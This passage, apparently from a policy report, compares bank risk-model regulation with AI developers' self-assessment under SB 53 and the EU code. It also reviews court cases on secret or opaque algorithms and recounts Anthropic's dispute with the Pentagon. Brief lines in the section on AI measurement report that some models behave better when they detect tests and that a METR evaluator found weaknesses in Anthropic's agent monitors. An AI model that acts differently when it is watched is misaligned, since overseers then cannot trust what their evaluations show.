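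The risk to a CDO's safest investors depends on whether its slices fail independently or together, even when the individual ratings stay the same. Suppose a CDO contains 100 slices, each with a 5% chance of failing, and these investors lose money only if more than 20 fail. If the failures are independent, the chance of that is less than one in a million. If the slices always fail together, as in a housing crash, it is one in 20.

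MacKenzie also found that the success of CDOs removed a check. Specialist investors had once bought the riskier mortgage slices and examined the loans behind them, but CDO managers outbid them and relied more on ratings. Financial incentives also contributed. The rating agencies earned fees from the banks whose products they rated, and in 2015 Standard & Poor's paid nearly $1.4 billion to settle claims that it had inflated ratings. But even if every analyst had been honest, nobody would have had the job of checking the assumption that the two groups shared.

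### The case for simple rules

In *The Dog and the Frisbee* (2012), Andrew Haldane and Vasileios Madouros of the Bank of England argued that regulators were wrong to answer complexity in finance with complex rules. A simple rule can solve a complex problem, as when a dog catches a frisbee by running so that the angle of its gaze stays roughly constant. The Basel banking rules grew from 30 pages in the first version to 616 in the third, which was adopted after the 2008 financial crisis. Haldane and Madouros argued that there have been too few banking crises to estimate thousands of parameters reliably, so a complex rule can fit past data closely and still fail in the next crisis.

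Their preferred measure was the leverage ratio, which is capital divided by total assets, with no risk weights. Among about 100 large banks at the end of 2006, they found that this ratio distinguished the banks that later failed from the survivors better than the risk-weighted ratio did. Northern Rock, a British mortgage lender, shows how relying on risk weights could go wrong. In the summer of 2007 regulators approved its internal models, and it raised its dividend by about 30% because the models lowered the capital it was required to hold. By September its customers were queuing to withdraw their savings. The immediate cause was that other lenders had stopped funding it, which neither ratio measures, but paying out more capital didn't help.

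Banks can game simple rules too. A leverage ratio requires the same capital against a government bond and a speculative loan, which gives a bank a reason to choose the loan. Under Basel I, banks needed no capital against a promise to lend for less than a year, so they promised to lend for 364 days. Lehman Brothers used an accounting device to take about $50 billion of assets off its balance sheet at the end of a quarter in 2008, which lowered the leverage it reported.

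Supporters of simple rules can answer that this kind of gaming is easier to spot. Anyone who reads a 364-day contract can guess that it was written to stay under a one-year limit, but economists needed a national loan register to find the bias in the German models. Behn and colleagues favour simpler rules for this reason, but they don't claim that Basel II did more harm than good. Banks that adopted internal models increased their lending by about 9% relative to other banks, and some borrowers presumably benefited.

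### The output floor

In 2017 the Basel Committee combined the two approaches in a rule called the output floor. A bank may still use its own models, but its total risk-weighted assets cannot be less than 72.5% of what the standard approach would give.

Suppose the standard approach gives a bank 100 million in risk-weighted assets, and its own models give 50 million. At 8%, the bank would need 8 million in capital under the standard approach or 4 million under its own models. With the floor, it must use 72.5 million, so it needs 5.8 million. If the bank cut its own figure to 40 million, it would still need 5.8 million. In the delegation model's terms, the regulator hands over the decision up to a limit.

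The floor works without supervisors having to prove that a model is wrong, which they found very hard to do. But it also limits what banks can gain from a model that is right. If the bank's loans are safe enough that 50 million is the correct figure, it can take on riskier loans until its model gives 72.5 million and still need no extra capital.

The floor's effect also depends on its level. The European Union started phasing it in at 50% in 2025 and is due to reach 72.5% in 2030. At 50%, the bank in the example would not have needed any more capital. Even the full floor might have had little effect in Germany, where the average risk weight was 49.0% under internal models, about 80% of the 61.6% under the standard approach. If the two groups of loans were comparable, an average portfolio would have met the 72.5% floor even though the bank's model underestimated defaults. The floor would have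 raised capital requirements only for the banks with the most optimistic models, which is useful but leaves most of the error in place.

### What AI developers measure for themselves

AI developers have even more freedom over their measurements than the German banks had. Two sets of rules cover most of the leading companies. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies its main duties to developers with revenue above $500 million that have trained a model using more than 10^26 computing operations. The European Union's 2025 code of practice for general-purpose AI is voluntary, but companies that sign it can use it to show they comply with the AI Act.

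SB 53 requires such a developer to publish a framework describing how it assesses catastrophic risk, which the law defines as the risk that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The developer must explain what thresholds it uses and what it does when a model reaches them. When it releases a new model, it must publish a summary of its risk assessment and state how far it involved outside evaluators, but it doesn't have to involve any. It must report serious incidents to the state, normally within 15 days. The state can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation if a developer breaks these rules, makes misleading statements about catastrophic risk, or doesn't follow its own framework. The law doesn't penalize a developer for choosing a threshold that its models will never reach.

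The EU code is stricter. It requires every signatory to assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. The company must send the EU's AI Office a report on each model and justify its methods. It must also use independent outside evaluators, unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe or the company cannot find anyone qualified. But the company still sets its own thresholds and decides how much risk is acceptable, subject to the AI Office's objections.

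| Decision | Bank with internal models | Developer under SB 53 | Developer under the EU code |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| What to measure | Rules specify it, such as the chance of default in a year | Law defines catastrophe; developer chooses the warning signs | Code names four risks; developer chooses the warning signs |
| How to measure it | Bank chooses; supervisor approves in advance | Developer chooses | Developer chooses and must justify the choice |
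| What result requires action | A formula converts every estimate into capital | Developer sets the threshold | Developer sets the threshold and must justify it |
| Check against events | Yearly for loans, daily for trading | Reports of serious incidents | Reports of serious incidents |
| Standard result for comparison | Yes | No | No |

In September 2026 the head of Anthropic acknowledged the problem in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026). He wrote that Anthropic's reports on its models already run to hundreds of pages, but "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit". He proposed that every leading developer give outside evaluators lasting access close to an employee's, and committed Anthropic to doing so. Ball (2026), who grades companies' documentation every week, singled out the remark about omissions in *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models*.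 He took it as confirmation that a long report is not necessarily complete.

The statement is accurate under both sets of rules. SB 53 requires a summary but lets the developer write it, while the EU code specifies more of the contents but relies on the developer's own tests. Outsiders sometimes comment on the result. In 2026, METR published reviews of Anthropic's risk reports, and a METR staff member spent three weeks attacking some of the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its own agents, finding several new weaknesses. Anthropic gave METR access voluntarily. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) reports that the company had begun working with embedded evaluators by November, and proposes making risk assessment, testing and auditing legal duties.

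Amodei supports his plan with the example of bank supervisors who work alongside a bank's employees. JPMorgan's case shows how this arrangement can fail. In 2012, the bank halved its reported risk while dozens of examiners were in the building. The examiners had access to the information but did not ask about it.

The banking studies also suggest that a firm's measurements deserve the most suspicion when the firm is under pressure, since banks skewed their estimates most when they were short of capital. An AI developer might face similar pressure when a rival is about to release a better model or when its share price depends on a launch. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agrees with Amodei that commercial racing makes the dangers worse, but points out that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares. No one has shown that a developer weakened a test because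 of such pressure, but no one has the data to rule it out either, because outsiders rarely see the tests that a company ran but didn't report.

### What AI has no equivalent of

The biggest gap is that regulators have no agreed standard method for calculating how dangerous an AI model is, which they would need to set a floor. The Basel Committee could set its floor at 72.5% because every bank can also calculate its risk-weighted assets by a method it did not design. The rates of harmful behaviour that Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute measured for Claude Mythos 5.1 differed by a factor of about 100. A regulator that wanted to set a floor would have to decide which figure to start from, and whether either is a good guide to the model's behaviour in real use.

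Comparisons like the one Plosser and Santos made are also rare in AI. Banks that share a loan must each estimate the same borrower's risk, but AI developers mostly publish tests of their own models. In 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI tested some of each other's public models and published the results. The exercise was voluntary, and each company used its own tests.

AI regulators also lack outcomes to compare with predictions. German banks had more than 66,000 lending relationships in 2008 alone, and about 3% of those under internal models ended in default within a year. Catastrophes caused by AI are too rare for anyone to check an estimate that a model has a one-in-1,000 chance of causing one. Developers could predict more common events, such as how many times in a million runs an agent will break into a system without permission, and check those predictions against their logs, but neither SB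 53 nor the EU code requires this.

Regulators can measure an AI system more easily when it has one narrow task. A hospital, for example, can compare a program's reading of a scan with what surgeons later find. By early 2025 the US Food and Drug Administration had authorised more than 1,250 medical devices that use AI, about three-quarters of them in radiology. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* rates the agency's accountability arrangements as strong, partly because it publishes summaries of its decisions, keeps a database of adverse events and can recall a device. The same paper warns that disclosure stops working as a remedy when a system can detect a test and change its behaviour. Some AI models do behave better in situations that look like tests.

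Measurement errors can also be harder to correct in AI than in banking. When a bank underestimates its risk, it still has some capital, and the regulator can order it to raise more. An AI developer uses its measurements mostly to decide whether to release a model and with what safeguards, and it cannot recall a model's weights once it has published them.

AI law contains one simple measure that companies don't choose, the amount of computation used in training. SB 53 sets its threshold at 10^26 operations, and the AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk above 10^25. Like other simple rules, these thresholds can be avoided, because a developer can stay just below them or find a way to get the same ability from less computation. They also determine only which companies must assess their models and report on them. To work like the output floor, a threshold would have to trigger a minimum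 set of safeguards regardless of the developer's own test results, and regulators would first have to agree on those safeguards.

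## Whether "we cannot explain it" excuses a harmful decision

A bank supervisor who doubts a risk model can demand the data behind it. Someone imprisoned or fired partly because of a model usually can't, and may not find anyone who will take responsibility for the decision. If a rejected loan applicant complains, the bank can say it relied on a vendor's score, and the vendor can say that the bank made the decision and that the model is a trade secret or too complicated to explain. Each answer may be true, but together they leave the applicant with nothing to contest.

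Companies have denied responsibility for their AI systems in legal disputes. Air Canada's chatbot gave a grieving passenger wrong advice about refunds, and in 2024 the airline argued, in effect, that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. A tribunal in British Columbia rejected this and awarded the passenger about C$650 in damages. The same year, Workday, whose software screens job applicants, asked a federal court in California to dismiss a discrimination claim, arguing that it was not the employer. The judge let the claim proceed on the theory that Workday had acted as the employers' agent, reasoning that employers could otherwise escape the law by handing the screening to a vendor.

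A company using a secrecy defence says it could explain a decision but the explanation is confidential. A company using a complexity defence says that nobody could explain the decision, or that the person asking couldn't use the explanation. These defences match two of Burrell's three kinds of opacity. Abiri notes that they differ in law but have much the same effect on the person subject to the decision.

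### A secret score at sentencing

Prosecutors in Wisconsin said Eric Loomis had driven the car in a drive-by shooting. He denied it and pleaded guilty to two lesser charges. Before sentencing, the judge received a report with scores from COMPAS, a program that predicts reoffending. COMPAS rated Loomis a high risk on all three of its scales. The report warned that the scores were not meant to decide whether someone goes to prison or for how long. The judge nevertheless cited "the risk assessment tools" among the reasons for ruling out probation, and sentenced him to six years in prison and five under supervision.

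Loomis argued that he could not challenge his COMPAS scores because the developer, Northpointe, would not disclose how it weighed the factors. The Wisconsin Supreme Court ruled against him in *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016), reasoning that he had seen the same scores as the judge and could check the 21 answers about his record that the report listed. It also accepted the judge's later statement that the sentence would have been exactly the same without COMPAS.

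Checking the answers has some value, but it doesn't test how the program turned them into a score. Loomis could have corrected the entry saying that he had 12 previous arrests. He could not find out how much his score would have fallen if the number had been five, or whether the program had added up his answers correctly. The two sides even disagreed about how COMPAS used gender, which Northpointe could presumably have settled with a short explanation.

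This defence relied on secrecy much more than complexity. One of the concurring opinions cites research in which a model using only gender, age, age at first arrest and number of arrests predicted as well as COMPAS. Wisconsin could have used a short formula that any defendant could have recalculated.

The court did restrict the scores. They may not determine whether someone goes to prison or how severe the sentence is, and judges must give independent reasons for the sentence. Reports must also warn that the method is secret, that nobody had yet validated it on people in Wisconsin, and that some studies suggest it overrates the risk from minority offenders. A judge who reads this knows that the score may be wrong but not by how much, so the warning is little help in deciding how much weight to give it. The chief justice added that judges may "consider" COMPAS but not "rely" on it. That is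 hard to check, because the only evidence is usually what the judge says afterwards.

Justice Shirley Abrahamson, who agreed with the result, wrote that the court's lack of understanding of COMPAS was "a significant problem". The justices had repeatedly asked the lawyers how COMPAS worked but got few answers. Northpointe had offered to file a brief, but the court had turned it down. In June 2017, the US Supreme Court declined to hear the case (SCOTUSblog, *Loomis v. Wisconsin*).

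### Teachers who could not check their scores

Houston's school district scored its teachers with EVAAS, a statistical system from the software company SAS. EVAAS compares the growth in a teacher's students' test scores with the state average and divides the difference by its standard error. A teacher whose students fell 4 points short, with a standard error of 2, would get −2. A score below −2 put a teacher in the bottom category. An expert for the teachers testified that −1.99 and −2.01 are not meaningfully different.

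SAS kept its code secret even from the district, which neither checked the scores nor paid anyone else to check them. In *Houston Federation of Teachers v. Houston Independent School District* (2017), the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Texas ruled that the teachers' claim of unfair procedure could go to trial. The teachers' expert had seen far more of the code than any teacher could, but still could not reproduce the scores. Because the system compared teachers with one another, correcting one score could change everyone else's. The district told teachers that it would not recalculate an individual score, partly because it would have to pay to rerun the whole analysis.

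The judge relied on an earlier case about two air traffic controllers who lost their jobs over drug tests. The laboratory's samples had been destroyed, so the controllers could not have them retested, and an appeals court overturned the dismissals. The district replied that the teachers' demand would put SAS out of business. The judge answered that a public agency basing such decisions on secret algorithms can drop the policy, "while leaving the trade secrets intact". The same answer applies when an agency says its algorithm is too complex to explain, because it doesn't matter why the teachers can't check the score.

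The teachers lost their other claims. They had argued that EVAAS was biased and unstable, but the Constitution lets governments use "blunt tools", and one of the teachers' own experts had conceded that the scores correlate with teachers' effect on test results. The district could therefore use a mediocre measure, as long as someone outside SAS could verify it.

The parties settled that October, after the district had already stopped using EVAAS. According to the union's press release, which Ravitch (2017) reproduces, the district agreed not to dismiss teachers over value-added scores that they cannot independently test. The American Federation of Teachers said that this ended such dismissals in practice, because the district had no contractor willing or able to meet the court's standard. *Houston district agrees not to use teacher evaluation method* (American School & University, 2017) reports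 that the district also paid $237,000 towards the union's legal fees.

### Care hours that officials could not explain

Arkansas pays for carers who help disabled and elderly people live at home. Until 2016 a nurse visited each person and decided how many hours of help to allow. The state then kept the nurse's questionnaire of more than 280 questions, but used an algorithm to put each person into one of 23 groups based on the answers, each with a fixed number of hours.

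Legal Aid of Arkansas' *ARChoices*, a guide by the lawyers who sued the state, says the change cut hours for 47% of recipients, about 4,000 people. Senior officials testified that they did not understand the algorithm and knew of nobody in the department who could explain it. The department had also lost the data it had used to set each group's hours. In one federal trial, the vendor's software and the system's inventor got different results for the same person.

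The algorithm consisted of 16 pages of rules for sorting people. Officials could not explain it mainly because they had never learned how it worked, not because it was secret or mathematically difficult. An agency in that position can make its own failure to train anyone sound like a problem with the technology.

The plaintiffs won mostly because the state had not given proper notice. In the federal case, the U.S. District Court's *Ledgerwood et al v. Gillespie*, a recipient named Ethel Jacobs won because the state had not properly told her why it was cutting her hours, but she lost her claim that the state had no ascertainable standards. The judge had earlier refused to stop the state from using the questionnaire. In a separate state case, recipients said the algorithm had cut their hours by 43% on average, and the state's Supreme Court upheld a temporary order protecting them, according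 to Justia's *Arkansas Department of Human Services v. Ledgerwood*. In May 2018, a judge barred the algorithm altogether until the state adopted it with proper public notice, the Associated Press (2018) reports.

These victories did not bring back the nurses' judgement. The Arkansas Department of Human Services says the federal government had approved the programme on the understanding that the state would use an objective tool. The Arkansas Democrat-Gazette reports that when the state asked about returning to nurses, a federal official replied that the government "would not approve a subjective methodology such as professional discretion". The official had a point, because two nurses might give the same person different hours without being able to say exactly why. But a recipient could at least argue with a nurse. The state soon revived the algorithm through an emergency rule and replaced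 it with another system in 2019.

### Genetic expertise and secret code

In April 2017 police in Jersey City saw two men fire into a crowd, killing one person and wounding a ten-year-old girl. The officers arrested Corey Pickett nearby and found a revolver and a ski mask along the route he had taken. The DNA on the revolver was too scarce or too mixed for ordinary analysis, so the state sent the data to Cybergenetics, a company whose TrueAllele program is designed for such samples.

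The program calculates a likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the data if the suspect contributed to the sample, divided by the probability of the data if an unrelated person did instead. If the first probability is one in 1,000 and the second is one in a million, the ratio is 1,000. Both probabilities depend on assumptions in the software, such as how often a fragment of DNA goes undetected. A jury can't check the ratio against a known answer, because nobody knows whose DNA is on the gun.

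Mark Perlin, a founder of Cybergenetics, testified for the state. When Pickett's lawyers asked to see the source code, Perlin objected that it was a trade secret and that reading it would be hopeless. The code has about 170,000 lines, and at ten lines an hour one person would need eight and a half years of full-time work. But if the code is that hard to understand, competitors would also struggle to profit from seeing it, which weakens the trade secret objection. Reviewers also don't need to read every line, since they can run the program on test cases and look for errors where the results are strange.

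Cybergenetics did offer an inspection, but the reviewer would have had to work under video surveillance, take only handwritten notes, and accept an automatic $1 million penalty for any breach. The company later relaxed some of these terms but kept most.

In *State of New Jersey v. Corey Pickett* (2021), the New Jersey Appellate Division ordered access to TrueAllele's code under a protective order, so that Pickett could challenge the software before the judge decided whether to admit the evidence. The court held that the method needed acceptance among computer scientists as well as geneticists. A geneticist can say that the mathematics is sound without knowing whether the program carries it out correctly. Of the 36 studies validating TrueAllele, seven had appeared in peer-reviewed journals, and Perlin, the software's developer, was an author of six of those.

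Eighteen other courts had refused such requests. The first, in Pennsylvania in 2012, relied on two studies without mentioning that Perlin had worked on both, and later courts cited that decision without looking further. The New Jersey judges called the result a "house of cards". Authority can grow this way much as it does around Sperber's gurus, whose admirers each rely on the admirers before them.

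The New Jersey court's evidence was uneven. Its best example was a program that New York City's medical examiner had used in thousands of cases. An outside expert eventually examined the code and found that it dropped some of the DNA data from its calculation without telling users. The court's other example was a rival program, STRmix. STRmix (2021), a rebuttal published by the program's makers, says that briefs in the case misdescribed it. The court acknowledged that the STRmix errors were first revealed by testing, not by reading the code. That weakens the argument for reading code in particular, but not the argument for independent checks.

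### Why the courts disagreed

| Case | Main excuse | What the court required |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Loomis | Secrecy | Written warnings; no disclosure |
| Houston teachers | Secrecy, and scores nobody outside SAS could reproduce | A way to verify the score, or no dismissals based on it |
| Arkansas care hours | Officials' ignorance | Reasons for each cut, and public notice of the rule |
| Pickett | Secrecy and complexity | Access to the code under a protective order |

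Loomis faced years in prison but got less protection than a teacher facing dismissal, so the seriousness of the harm does not explain the difference. Procedure explains part of it, because judges have wide discretion at sentencing and the ordinary rules of evidence don't apply there.

How closely the judges examined the way the score was used mattered more. Wisconsin and the Houston school district both said the score was only one factor. The Wisconsin court accepted the sentencing judge's word on this. The Houston judge read the district's targets, which called for removing at least 85% of teachers with "ineffective" ratings, and concluded that no hearing officer could freely disregard the score.

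The winning plaintiffs also had evidence that someone had tried to check the system and failed, or that a similar system had gone wrong. Loomis's expert could identify what the court did not know about COMPAS, but had no error to show. People often need access to a system to find the errors that would persuade a court to grant that access.

Deference also makes sense only if the body being deferred to has relevant knowledge. When the US Supreme Court deferred to nuclear regulators in 1983, the agency at least had scientists on staff and had given its reasons. Houston's school district had never checked a score, and Arkansas officials could not explain theirs.

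Four cases can't settle the law, and they carry different weight. Loomis is the decision of a state's highest court, while the Houston ruling came from a single magistrate judge before any trial. All four systems were mostly sets of rules or equations that people had written, and none was a neural network whose makers could not understand how it worked, so the courts have hardly faced a genuine complexity defence. The Houston approach would still work against such a network, but the order in Pickett would do little, because the code would show how the vendor trained the network and not why it gave a particular answer.

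### Laws that demand a reason

Since the 1970s, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act has entitled refused applicants in the United States to the specific reasons for the refusal. Under the Act's regulation, failing to reach a qualifying score is not a sufficient reason. In May 2022 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau stated in a circular that these rules apply to complex algorithms, and that a lender can't excuse a missing or vague reason by saying that its technology is too opaque to understand. A lender that can't identify the reasons therefore can't lawfully use the model for credit decisions.

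The circular only interpreted the law, and in May 2025 the bureau withdrew 67 of its guidance documents. The duty is in the statute and the regulation, which only Congress or a formal rulemaking can change, so it doesn't depend on any circular. The bureau may still enforce the duty less if its priorities change, but refused applicants can sue on their own.

European data protection law reaches a similar result. An Austrian mobile operator refused a customer a contract costing about €10 a month after an automated credit check by Dun & Bradstreet. When the customer asked how the check worked, Dun & Bradstreet claimed a trade secret. In February 2025 the EU's Court of Justice ruled in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* that the customer was entitled to an explanation of how the company had actually used the personal data. The explanation had to be clear, so handing over a complex formula would not be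 enough, but saying how different data would have changed the result might be. A company that claims a trade secret must show the information to the court or the data protection authority, which then weighs the customer's right to an explanation against the company's interest in secrecy. Under this ruling, a company can't avoid scrutiny by claiming that its system is secret or too complex to explain.

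Article 86 of the EU's AI Act adds a right to an explanation from whoever uses a high-risk system to make a decision that seriously affects a person, such as one about credit or a job. The explanation covers the system's role and the main elements of the decision, which a bank could describe without knowing how its model works inside. This right was originally due to start on 2 August 2026. The Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments the European Commission proposed in November 2025, moves the rules for these high-risk systems to 2 December 2027. The delay applies to the chapter that classifies systems as high-risk, but Article 86 is in a different chapter. If a bank refuses someone credit between those dates, that person could argue that the right already exists, and the bank could reply that its system does not yet count as high-risk.

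In August 2025, the US federal courts' rules committee published a draft Rule 707 on machine-generated evidence. If a party offered a machine's output without an expert witness, the output would have to meet the standard for expert testimony, including the use of reliable methods, reliably applied. The rule is not in force and could not take effect before December 2027. It would close a gap, but it would not have helped in the cases above, because it covers only federal courts, Loomis concerned sentencing, and in Pickett the state had an expert.

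### Liability without understanding

Unlike rules about reasons, strict liability doesn't require anyone to understand anything about the model. Under the usual rule of negligence, an injured person must show that the company was careless, which is difficult if nobody can say what went wrong inside the system. Under strict liability, the company pays if its system caused the harm, no matter how careful the company was.

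Suppose a company's system makes 1,000 mistakes a year, each of which costs somebody €2,000. An extra check would cost the company €600,000 a year and halve the mistakes, preventing €1 million of harm. Under a negligence rule, victims would have to prove that the check existed and that a careful company would have used it. Under strict liability, the company pays for every mistake, so adding the check saves it €400,000 a year, and a judge doesn't need to know how the system works.

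This depends on victims claiming compensation. If only one in five does, the company pays €400,000 a year instead of €2 million. The check would then save only €200,000, so the company would not spend €600,000 on it. People can't claim for a mistake they never discover, so strict liability needs a duty to tell people that a system made or shaped the decision.

A milder rule keeps the test of fault but changes who must prove it. Whoever has the burden of proof loses when there is too little evidence, as is often the case with an opaque model. In an 1863 English case, a barrel of flour fell from a warehouse window and hit a man, who could not say how it happened. The court held that barrels don't normally fall out of windows unless somebody has been careless, so the warehouse owner had to explain the accident. A similar rule for AI would give companies a reason to keep logs and choose models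 they can test, because they would lose the case if their records were poor.

Under the EU's new Product Liability Directive, secrecy and complexity can both count against a product's maker. The directive covers software, including AI, that reaches the market after 9 December 2026. The maker is liable for harm from a defect without proof of carelessness. A court must presume the defect if the maker withholds relevant evidence. It must also presume a defect, or its role in the harm, if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the claim is likely to be right. The maker can try to rebut either presumption.

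The directive has two large gaps. It provides compensation for injury, property damage and loss of data, but not for a refused loan or a lost job. And unless a member state decides otherwise, a maker can avoid liability by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time. Makers of neural networks may therefore be able to use complexity as a defence again. The Commission had proposed a separate law to help people prove fault in AI cases, but abandoned it in 2025.

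### Objections to refusing the excuse

Demanding explanations could deprive people of useful systems. Zittrain (2022), in *Intellectual Debt*, notes that the label of modafinil, a drug that keeps people awake, lists its mechanism as unknown. Aspirin went on sale in the 1890s, long before anyone explained how it works. Zittrain calls such knowledge a debt, because people get the benefit before they have the theory, and thinks it is often worth taking on. But regulators approve unexplained drugs after trials that show their effects, and Houston's scores and Arkansas's care hours had no comparable trials. The drug examples therefore support accepting evidence of results in place of an explanation, a standard that an opaque model can meet. Strict liability also addresses this objection better than a right to reasons does, because it lets a company use any model whose benefits exceed the harm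 the company pays for.

Companies may also come up with explanations after the decision. Suppose a bank's model refuses applicants who have both high debts and a new job, but accepts those with only one of these. Changing either fact would reverse a refusal, so the bank can truthfully give either as the reason, and may choose the less awkward one. If the model has hundreds of inputs, the bank has far more reasons to choose from, and different methods of explaining the same model can rank the inputs differently. Courts can reduce this problem by preferring explanations that someone can test over lists of "main factors", which are harder to prove wrong. If a bank says that it would have accepted an applicant with €300 less debt, an auditor can change that number and run the model again.

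Money can't repair some harms, such as years lost to prison or months in which a disabled person goes without care. That is why the courts in Arkansas ordered the state to stop cutting hours of care while the case continued. When the need is urgent, the impartial review that Abiri recommends has to happen before the decision takes effect.

Some harms would also exceed what the responsible company could pay. A company worth $10 billion might have a model with a one-in-1,000 chance each year of causing $1 trillion of damage. The expected harm is $1 billion a year, but the company can lose only its $10 billion, so its expected loss is at most $10 million a year. It has no financial reason to spend more than that on prevention, even under strict liability. Compulsory insurance would narrow the gap, but no insurer could pay $1 trillion either. The legal scholar Gabriel Weil has proposed that courts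 add punitive damages in smaller accidents, to charge companies in advance for the larger disasters they risked. That would work only if smaller accidents come first and courts can estimate how close the company came to disaster, which again requires understanding the model.

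## When opacity is a reason to take control from developers

Some AI disasters could cost more than any company or insurer could pay, so the threat of a lawsuit won't prevent them. A government might instead take certain decisions away from developers in advance. People who want this often start from the premise that nobody fully understands the models, but they disagree about what follows from it.

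| Conclusion | Who holds it | What they have to add to the premise |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Stop training more capable models | Yudkowsky and Soares; some employees of AI developers | Nobody will learn to control such models in time, and governments can enforce a halt everywhere |
| Let the state block a model's training or release | Amodei | Testers can recognise a dangerous model, and officials will use the power only for safety |
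| Bar a particular supplier | The US Department of Defense | This supplier deserves less trust than others whose models are just as opaque |

VandeHei and Allen (2026) report in *AI leaders beg* that many people at OpenAI and Anthropic believe their most powerful internal models can no longer be released safely, and that some, like advocates of a halt outside the companies, want to stop training new ones. Amodei calls a halt "both infeasible and undesirable", because authoritarian states would carry on and because he thinks people can build AI safely. He adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise. He agrees with the advocates of a halt that people understand too little now, but they disagree about whether people can learn enough in time. In his September essay, Amodei wrote that a pause made little sense in 2023, when the models were too weak to teach researchers much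 about the dangers. He now considers the models "an almost endless gold mine of insight", so extra time would be useful.

### The "mysterious creature" and the charge of capture

*Technological Optimism and Appropriate Fear* (Clark, 2025) is a speech that Clark gave at a conference in Berkeley and published in October 2025. He recalled seeing frightening shapes in his dark bedroom as a child, then turning on the light and finding a pile of clothes. With AI, he said, people turn on the light and find real creatures, while others spend a great deal of money to persuade them that they see only clothes. He described the models as grown and not fully understood, and said the newest one sometimes seemed to act as though it knew it was a tool.

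Clark's demands were mild by comparison. He wanted the public to make companies publish data on jobs, mental health and misaligned systems ("Force us to publish details on this"), and he wanted policymakers to listen more to labour groups and religious leaders. He said his policy ideas didn't depend on whether the models were self-aware. A plain statement that nobody can fully predict the models would have supported the same demands, so describing them as a creature mainly added fear to the argument.

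David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, replied that Anthropic was "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". Pietsch (2025), in *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*, also quotes him blaming the company for a "state regulatory frenzy" that was hurting start-ups. A few weeks earlier, California had passed SB 53, which Anthropic had supported.

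In *White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns*, Albergotti (2025) judged from long experience of corporate spin that Clark and Amodei meant what they said. The article quotes Liron Shapira, a commentator on AI safety, who agreed that Anthropic's staff were sincere but thought this made the company hypocritical. He argued that by building AI, Anthropic makes it seem acceptable for anybody to build it. The YouTuber Rob Miles, debating Shapira, thought Anthropic was well placed to work on safety but said "it would be better if none of us were progressing towards" superintelligence. Sacks and Shapira both accused Anthropic of profiting from talk of danger, but Sacks wanted fewer rules, while Shapira wanted the company to stop building AI.

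### The Pentagon and Claude

American defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024. In July 2025 the Department of Defense (which the Trump administration calls the Department of War) signed an agreement with Anthropic worth up to $200 million. That autumn the Department asked Anthropic to permit "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept two, on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans.

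In its *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California later summarized each side's arguments. Amodei told officials that Claude could not yet carry out autonomous warfare reliably. He wrote that the limits came from "our understanding of how these particular models behave", and that he wasn't questioning the Department's expertise in military operations. A company can take this position and still admit that nobody fully understands the models, since it can know that a model fails at something without knowing why.

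Reliability doesn't explain the limit on surveillance nearly as well. Amodei warned that Claude might collect more about Americans than its user intended, but his larger objection was that AI allows kinds of surveillance that lawmakers never anticipated. A perfectly reliable model would make that problem worse. His objection is political, and building Claude gave Anthropic no special authority on it. Even so, a company may decline to sell a product for a purpose it thinks is wrong, and Amodei offered to help the Department move to another supplier.

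On 24 February 2026 the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, told Anthropic that Claude had "exquisite capabilities" and that the company's concerns were understandable, but that other suppliers had never raised them and would never hold a veto over the Department. He didn't call the models unsafe. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept all lawful uses. If it refused, he would either declare it a risk to the military's supply chain or consider using emergency powers to compel it to supply Claude. Together, the threats treated Claude as both dangerous and indispensable. More than an hour before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, writing that decisions about how the military fights belong to the commander-in-chief.

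The government's technical case came mostly afterwards, in a four-page memorandum. The case relied on the claim that Anthropic could still access Claude after the Department had installed it, which turned out to be untrue. The government then conceded that Claude was no riskier to national security than any other "black box" model. Its remaining reason for singling out Anthropic was that it had lost trust in the company because of what it called the company's hostility in the press.

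Hegseth had used two laws, so two courts heard the dispute. One, from 2018, sends challenges straight to the federal appeals court in Washington. Notice & Comment, a blog on administrative law, points out that the government rarely uses this law and could have ended its dealings with Anthropic through ordinary procurement.

In San Francisco, Judge Rita Lin blocked the ban in March and ruled against the government in August. She found that the government had punished Anthropic for its public criticism, had denied it a fair process, and had no basis for thinking the company would sabotage its model. The Department could choose any supplier it liked, but it had also tried to stop its contractors from doing any business with Anthropic. Its lawyers had by then backed away from that position, telling the court that contractors could use Claude for work unrelated to the Department, according to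 the law firm Wiley's *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk "Designation"*.

The appeals court, by contrast, declined in April to suspend Hegseth's formal decision of 3 March. The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026) excerpts the order. The Washington Examiner's *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon's 'supply chain risk' designation* quotes the judges weighing financial harm to one company against having courts manage the military's supply of AI during a war. Bloomberg's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026) reports that at a hearing in May, Judge Neomi Rao called Claude "a fundamental black box". The government's lawyer feared that Anthropic wanted "an operational veto" and might have built in limits the military didn't know about. Judge Karen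 Henderson saw no evidence of malice and called Hegseth's decision "a spectacular overreach".

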